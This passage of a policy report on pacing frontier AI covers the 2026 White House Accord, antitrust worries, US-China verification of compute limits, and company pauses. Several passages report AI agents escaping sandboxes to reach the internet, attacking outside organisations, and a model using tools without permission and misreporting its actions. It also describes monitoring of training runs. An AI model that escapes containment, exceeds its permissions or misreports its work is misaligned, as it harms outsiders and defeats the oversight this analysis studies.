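- Appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure the company deals with what they find.

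Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories chose no common auditor or method of testing. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* listed the dates that officials and the companies added on 3 December. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee should aim to have met. These dates are easy to check, but nobody has set a penalty for missing them.

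The Accord does not address the pace of AI development. Its text contains no capability threshold, waiting period or limit on compute, and a company could meet all four commitments while training its next model as fast as possible. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

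The companies' promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" could still matter for pacing. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggested that it might work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted, but it probably gives less protection than a waiver would. In *Socony-Vacuum*, the oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court said that such approval gave them no immunity because they had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. Trump's signature makes a federal lawsuit over discussions of safety standards less likely, but subscribers could still sue if the meetings produced a limit on training.

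### The cartel objection

An agreement to slow down could make the companies richer even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three developers each spend $40 billion a year on training because each fears falling behind. If they all cut this to $30 billion, each saves $10 billion a year and keeps its share of the market, while customers wait longer for better models. Each model also earns money for longer before a successor replaces it. The companies' willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that a slowdown is necessary.

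According to Clubic, David Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and said their request for an exemption was a pretext for building a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The leading companies could also use a common threshold against smaller competitors. If they based the test on their own methods, a newcomer with a different but equally safe design might fail it. Large shareholdings also give the industry's biggest companies reasons not to compete hard. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic.

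There is precedent for the suspicion. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on air pollution to delay the equipment that would have reduced it. The carmakers, who had presented the programme as cooperation for the public good, settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Kanter has said that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. Zuckerberg argues that they already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because customers will not buy dangerous products. His argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice, but less so for an attack on outsiders such as Hugging Face, because the harm falls on people who never chose the model.

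Supporters of pacing can reply that an agreement with the right terms would work poorly as a cartel. It could let companies set their own prices and keep their sales plans secret. It could also restrict only models that advance the frontier, giving smaller rivals time to catch up. Any developer that met the published conditions could join, and an outside body would choose the tests and hear complaints from companies that failed them.

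A standards body that anyone can join can still be abused if no one supervises it. In 1980 the private association that wrote America's main electrical safety code considered a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied. A body that set AI thresholds would need to limit how many votes any one interest could control, or leave the decision to people with no stake in the companies.

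The Defense Production Act's rules for voluntary agreements are a useful model because they require government officials to attend the meetings and make each agreement expire after five years unless the government renews it. A pacing agreement should expire much sooner. If companies had to apply for renewal every six months, they would have to show what safety work they had done with the extra time, and smaller competitors could object before the limits were renewed.

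## Agreements between states and how they could be verified

An agreement among American companies, even a lawful one, would not bind developers in China, which are only months behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long slowdown therefore needs at least these two governments to agree, and neither would sign without a way to tell whether the other was complying.

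### What an agreement on pace would contain

The governments would have to settle:

- what they limit, such as the size of training runs or the use of new models in research
- which countries and companies the limit covers
- how each side checks on the other
- who can tighten, loosen or end the limit
- what happens to a country that cheats.

Imperfect checks can deter cheating. Suppose a country gains 100 units if it finishes a secret project, but gains nothing and loses 50 to sanctions if others catch it first. On average, it loses by cheating if the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. If it would lose 400 to sanctions, the chance only has to be above 20%.

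Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator in the 1980s, thought verification was good enough if one side could detect a significant violation in time to keep the other from benefiting. A secret training run might take three months, so an annual inspection would usually come too late.

### A hotline for incidents

A hotline is the least demanding arrangement, and the United States and China have already agreed to set one up. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped a test and attacked American hospitals, Beijing could use the hotline to tell Washington that the attack was not deliberate and how to stop it.

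The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed such an "AI red phone", along with a regular working group on pacing and a joint promise to publish research on alignment and control. It also recommended that the two countries start with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat". Without a definition, each side could decide that its own incident was not serious enough to report. EconoTimes's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

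A hotline also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline does not slow development either, though incident reports could persuade both governments that they need to slow it.

### Common standards

OpenAI wants an international body to set standards for the most capable models. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company supported an American-led organisation with China as a member. In July, Altman proposed a forum that would assess capabilities and risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). OpenAI has since promised to advocate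 international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop.

Governments need a common measure before they can agree on a capability threshold, and standards would provide one. Some of this work has begun. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped found and the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can use.

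Altman's offer of access would attract countries that depend on American models. It gives China much less reason to join, because China has its own models and launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026. A country could also report false results under the standards unless the agreement adds inspections.

### A cap on training compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has far stricter terms. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

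Because better algorithms would weaken the cap, the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Members could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a forbidden project if necessary.

The upper limit is about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's leading models. The open model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. The treaty would therefore impose a long halt, which its drafters expect might last decades. They acknowledge that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian control, and that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

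Governments could use the same arrangements to pace AI development by setting a higher limit and adjusting it. An earlier draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), draws on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties and would have members meet at least once a year to review the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. A low threshold leaves more margin for error but is much harder to enforce.

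### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals can restrain each other without a treaty. If one state rushes to achieve AI dominance, others can sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres or their power supplies. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments agree on a ladder of escalation and build large data centres far from cities.

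The threat of attack works without trust between states, and even an uncertain threat makes a dash less attractive. But a state would have to know when to attack. Suppose it would lose 100 if its rival's project succeeded, it would lose an expected 30 to retaliation if it attacked, and the attack has a 50% chance of working. It should attack only if it thinks the project has more than a 60% chance of success. Nobody could be that confident early on, but a project with a strong feedback loop might later pass 60% within weeks, before the threatening state's spies noticed.

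Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage AI projects, because everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. A training run looks much the same whether it will produce a better chatbot or a decisive weapon. Sabotage might destroy chips but leave the model weights and the researchers' knowledge intact, and a strike on another nuclear power's territory could start a war. Threatening sabotage is also a poor way to set a gradual pace, since each state would choose its own red line and could move it without telling anyone.

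### How large a secret training run would be

Verification is easier for large training runs than for small ones. The table assumes that each H100 averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. The costs are based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 chips.

| Training run | Chips needed | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
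| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's limit) | 320 | 0.45 megawatts | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $100 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (threshold in California's law) | 32,000 | 45 megawatts | $1 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (roughly today's leading models) | 320,000 | 450 megawatts | $10 billion |

A site that draws 450 megawatts needs its own substations and large cooling plants. One that draws 0.45 megawatts uses about as much power as 370 American homes and could fit in an ordinary warehouse.

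MIRI's rule against more than 16 unmonitored chips addresses this problem. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 20 such clusters could reach it in three months if engineers trained one model across them over the internet. Researchers have already trained smaller models this way, though less efficiently. A limit near the frontier would avoid most of this difficulty, so pacing is easier to verify than a halt at MIRI's level.

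### Locating the chips

Inspectors would start with chip sales. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments can compare production records with customs data and owners' declarations. Analysts can use satellite images to find large data centres from their construction, cooling equipment and power lines, and already track the biggest ones this way.

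These methods would miss small sites and many chips that have already changed hands. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In 90 days, 140,000 H100s could perform more than 4 × 10²⁶ operations. China also makes its own chips, so inspectors would need access to its factories.

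A chip can help to prove its location by responding quickly to a trusted server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that responds with a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025. The method is nearly ready for new chips that stay connected, but it cannot locate a chip whose owner has disconnected it, and it does not show what the chip is doing.

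### Measuring what the chips do

In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas a chip used to answer customers' questions mostly exchanges data with a few nearby chips. Monitors on the network cables could therefore distinguish many large training runs from ordinary use, and power records could confirm how heavily the chips were used.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would need to check the computation itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a snapshot of the weights they hold. The developer would keep records of its training, which inspectors would use to check that the declared run produced the snapshots. They could also repeat randomly chosen parts of the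 training on computers that both sides trust.

Verifying agreements between states is further from ready than locating chips. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, including chip security features, attached monitoring devices and reports from staff. They also warned that engineers had yet to build some of the technology or test it against a determined attacker.

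### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors on site can count chips, compare serial numbers with sales records and put seals on monitoring equipment. They can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a forbidden run used 10% of a data centre's chips, the stored snapshots from a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one from that run. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access at first.

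Visits to declared sites don't show whether a state has undeclared ones, so a treaty would need challenge inspections, in which one side can demand access to a suspicious building at short notice. States might refuse these inspections because a data centre could hold military secrets or model weights worth billions of dollars.

The host state would worry that a foreign monitoring device was spying on it, while the inspectors would worry that a device built by the host was rigged. One solution is for the host to build 20 identical devices, let the inspectors choose ten to take apart, and install the other ten. Counting and sealing chips needs no new science, so governments could begin pilot inspections as soon as they agreed on access. Developing monitoring devices that both sides trust would take longer.

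### Interviewing staff

A researcher can discover a better algorithm without using many chips, so people may be the only source of evidence. Inspectors could interview engineers in private, and a treaty could offer whistleblowers asylum and money.

A forbidden project is harder to keep secret when many people know about it. If each of 100 employees independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With ten employees, the chance falls to 18%. AI that automates research could make whistleblowing a much weaker method of verification, because a project that once needed hundreds of researchers might need only a handful.

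Interviews can already be used to verify agreements, but they work less well where employees fear prison or where officials can coach them and threaten their families. Innocent employees may also look guilty because they are frightened.

### Chips that report on themselves

Future chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of their computations and send signed reports to inspectors. With these reports, inspectors could detect a large training run without anyone visiting the site, and the reports would reveal less of the developer's code than letting a person read the records would.

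A verification feature built into chips would miss most chips already in use and any that a country built without it. Owners would also have years to attack chips in their own buildings. In October 2025, researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from widely used secure processors, which also let them forge proof that Nvidia's protections were working.

Distrust is as large an obstacle to chip-based reporting as engineering. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for tracking features. Beijing is unlikely to rely on an American reporting system that it cannot take apart. Chip-based reporting is therefore the least ready of these methods for use between rivals, and even a trusted design would take several years to replace older chips.

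States could combine verification methods. Three independent checks that each have a 50% chance of detecting a project would together have an 87.5% chance of detecting it. The real figure would be lower because a government that hid a data centre from satellites would probably also choose its staff carefully.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that two hostile powers can accept intrusive checks. By 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. Each also stationed up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, the Americans in Votkinsk, Russia, and the Soviets in Magna, Utah.

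The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors measured the containers that left the factory and could X-ray them. Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would have a similar task, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and the host country will not let them see everything.

The comparison with missiles fails in other ways. One hidden missile would have proved a violation, but an inspector who found an extra rack of chips would still have to find out what the chips had been used for. Unlike a missile, a trained model can be copied onto a hard drive. A missile's range also stays the same, whereas a training run of a given size produces a more capable model every year. Private companies own most AI data centres, so inspections would put commercial secrets at risk as well as military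 ones.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took six years from the first talks to signature. The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew, partly because the treaty did not limit China. An AI agreement between two countries could fail for the same reason if a third country developed frontier models.

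### Talks between the United States and China

On 8 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was quoted by the Center for American Progress as saying: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first AI dialogue between the two governments. It was part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

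Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China and the United States agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Trump said at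 the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent later announced that both presidents wanted people involved in every military decision, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

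China and the United States set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The announced topics were incidents, testing and human control, and did not include a limit on the pace of development. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, a survey of relations published on 1 December, mentions no result from the dialogue.

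Chinese reactions to pacing have been mixed. The foreign ministry complained about fearmongering, but Beijing has not refused to discuss limits. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions, which the Center for American Progress took as a signal of Beijing's position. The United States would have to separate genuine threats from commercial competition and prove that any rules applied equally to American companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic, asking why the United States should not audit that company before asking China to restrict its own models.

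The Center for American Progress thought the second condition was already mostly met, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. But a state audit would not by itself let Chinese officials see the results. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a November article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested that the talks turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. This would be a modest step towards pacing, because both governments could impose such duties at home without inspecting each other.

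### Export controls and cooperation

Amodei wants to coordinate with China and also to keep advanced chips away from it. He argued in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

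Supporters can make a consistent case for doing both. A longer lead lets American companies slow down for longer without being overtaken. Controls also leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, and a government that expects to lose a race has more reason to negotiate an end to it.

A China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that Washington contradicts itself by advocating cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Four days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. The changes targeted Chinese companies that rent computing power in Southeast Asian data centres, and Beijing called the rules "economic coercion", according to WPXI.

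Some Western critics agree. The Decoder described Amodei's approach, which centres on an alliance of democracies, as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticised the belief behind the controls, which is that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins.

Trump and Xi met three days after the new chip rules, so the dispute has not stopped the talks, but it may make a serious agreement harder to reach. If both countries accepted the same cap on training, the United States would give up much of the benefit of having roughly nine times as much computing power as China, while under a cap that preserved the American lead, China would have to accept remaining second.

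Export controls could also weaken verification by encouraging China to make more of its own chips, outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies can track. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

Washington could instead use its export controls as a bargaining chip, offering China more chips in return for inspections and delivering them only to monitored data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, apparently because they will be out of date by then. That would give up the leverage without getting anything in return. The trade would work only if the United States were willing to let China catch up somewhat under supervision. Amodei's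 insistence that democracies stay ahead leaves little room for that, and is the part of his plan least compatible with a global agreement.

### Other countries and the United Nations

An AI-designed pathogen or a runaway botnet would spread beyond the countries that build frontier models. The Toda Peace Institute therefore argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow. It wants the UN General Assembly to begin a process on verification. It also wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting testing and reporting standards.

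In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on AI governance, but neither covers military AI or can give orders to developers. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The UN is better placed to train inspectors and publish impartial findings than to force either country to slow down.

Some countries without frontier developers have more direct influence. The Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines. Malaysia and Singapore host data centres full of advanced chips. If a treaty left these two countries out, a developer could use those data centres to train a model it had promised not to train at home.

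## How restraint has worked in practice

Frontier developers chose to slow down in 2026, except when the White House suspended two Anthropic models in June. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to stop and when they had done enough to start again. Biology and nuclear power have longer records of restraint, and in some of those cases outsiders could withhold money or shut a plant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

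| Decision | What stopped | What continued | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | ChatGPT and the service for software developers | 11 days |
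| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The release planned for October | Work on the underlying model | No end date |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Training it considered essential | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks for pretraining |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. During the pause, engineers cut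 risky work off from the internet and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which a capable model uses tools. When the monitors raise their most serious alarm, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false and are expected to stop the work if they can't.

These safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run it. If chips are the only limit, the same chips can do about 17% less work running monitored models, which is like losing two months a year. The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total.

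OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own test and does not separate the effect of the pause from that of other changes in Astra's training.

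On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in another training exercise reached the internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person, but its search tool returned irrelevant results. The agent then found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person saw it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

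OpenAI had argued that the training was safe partly because the model could not reach the live internet. When that assumption proved false, the company abandoned the run for good and paused similar work on its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap that allowed internet access and attacking its own defences again. The agents it used for those attacks found more ways out of their test environments, including routes to the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

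The September pause is the best example so far of a pause whose end depended on a test rather than a set date, and the test found faults. But OpenAI both wrote the condition for restarting and judged whether it had met it. The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The September incident also showed that OpenAI could misjudge whether its safeguards were ready.

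OpenAI then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but it was less reliable at explaining what it had done and sometimes used outside tools without permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). But OpenAI continued to refine the underlying system for later versions.

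Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its own models attacked outside organisations during security tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, according to Qianlong. The pause may have delayed two unreleased models, but it did not stop Anthropic from producing them. METR later learned that the company had finished training one in July and the other in August or September.

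No incident triggered the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company also postponed full internal use of one advanced model. It said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and it was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The number of fixes is hard to interpret unless we know how serious the problems were. The result of the delay will not be clear until Anthropic decides whether to begin training in January.

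### What rivals did meanwhile

None of these decisions led to a general slowdown. All three leading companies released models in the first three days of September. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to 9to5Mac; Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash the next day, according to iClarified; and OpenAI began offering Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP.

The same thing happened during OpenAI's September pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI itself launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week it announced the pause. It could do this because the pause covered training and testing, and these models were ready for customers.

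In November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before announcing that new frontier releases were on hold. Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported. Nobody can tell from release dates alone whether Google was less careful than its rivals. A model released in November may have finished training months earlier, and a company can do useful safety work without announcing a pause.

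OpenAI complained of the competitive cost of its September pause, but has not published a figure for it. Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading cannot show how investors would react if it lost customers to a faster rival.

Holding back a finished model can be more expensive. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a chatbot ready but kept testing it instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid. TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* estimated that the decision had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei suspected it was the right decision but told the magazine that it was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic also had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June.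 In a reply reproduced by thezvi, Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

Restricting Mythos gave companies time to repair the software they defend, so the public gained something even though rivals kept working. The 2022 decision achieved much less because it was meant to prevent a race that a single other company could start.

### A promise to pause, and its removal

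In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to hold back models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. According to TIME, Amodei hoped the policy would pressure competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to binding laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, and California now requires large developers to publish and follow one.

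The promise itself has been less durable. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to defining its ASL-4 standard by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025, it had written general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. The company replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024.

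In February 2026 Anthropic removed its central commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi.

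Anthropic's reasoning is sound but incomplete. A promise with this condition stops applying when the competition is close, which is when companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners. It also leaves Anthropic to judge the size of its own lead.

Anthropic slowed down twice even after removing the promise, so a company may show restraint without committing to it. But a rival or regulator could not have relied on either decision in advance. Amodei accepts this limit, and thezvi quotes his view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

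### How well companies kept their joint promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect unreleased weights. Nine more joined over the following year. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by breaking each commitment into specific actions and looking for public evidence that each company had taken them.

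OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because Wang and colleagues used public evidence, a zero could mean that a company had weak security or that it had good security and didn't disclose it, and in both cases outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its commitment.

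The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024 and four more joined later, come closer to pacing AI development. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below thresholds it had set itself. By late 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Some had published late. xAI, for example, had only a draft by the deadline and did not publish a finished version until August.

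Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded those 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 52%. Most companies did not say at what level of capability they would pause development.

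Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks rather than their behaviour, and used a stricter standard than the one agreed in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. But the gap they found most often was a missing threshold, and a company's promise to stop at a threshold means little if it has not chosen one.

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the promises into legal duties, mostly to publish and report. Commitments to pause have instead weakened. Anthropic's change in February seems to conflict with what it signed in Seoul, and the White House Accord of September 2026 contains no promise to stop. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of how well companies are keeping the Accord, whose first deadline is 31 December.

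### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Molecular biologists agreed to halt some of their experiments half a century ago. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, 11 prominent researchers led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

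There is no known case of anyone breaking the halt, although any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory could have done so and might have made an important discovery. No inspector could have caught a breach, but a biologist gains little from a result that nobody hears about, and publishing would have revealed the breach to the colleagues and funding bodies on whom a career depended.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on conditions for most of the experiments to resume. Experiments judged more dangerous required stronger physical barriers, and some also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the principles into rules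 for its grant recipients in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated that the feared accidents were unlikely.

The Asilomar agreement is the clearest precedent for conditional progress, because scientists set out safeguards and resumed work when they could meet them. It also covered a defined list of experiments, and no such list exists yet for a slowdown in frontier AI.

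The comparison with AI is weakest on money. The biologists worked mainly at universities, and the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was founded in 1976. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Berg wrote in 2008 that such a meeting would be much harder to hold now that many scientists worked for private companies. Many AI researchers already work for private companies, which can profit from a secret advance without publishing it.

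### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

In October 2014 the American government stopped some gain-of-function research on viruses by withholding funding. Earlier that year, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous flu virus, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The White House announced that the government would not fund new work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

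The pause did not bind other countries, and a laboratory with private or foreign funding could legally continue. Within the United States, the NIH could check compliance because it read grant applications and progress reports. It also controlled funding that researchers could not easily replace. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted.

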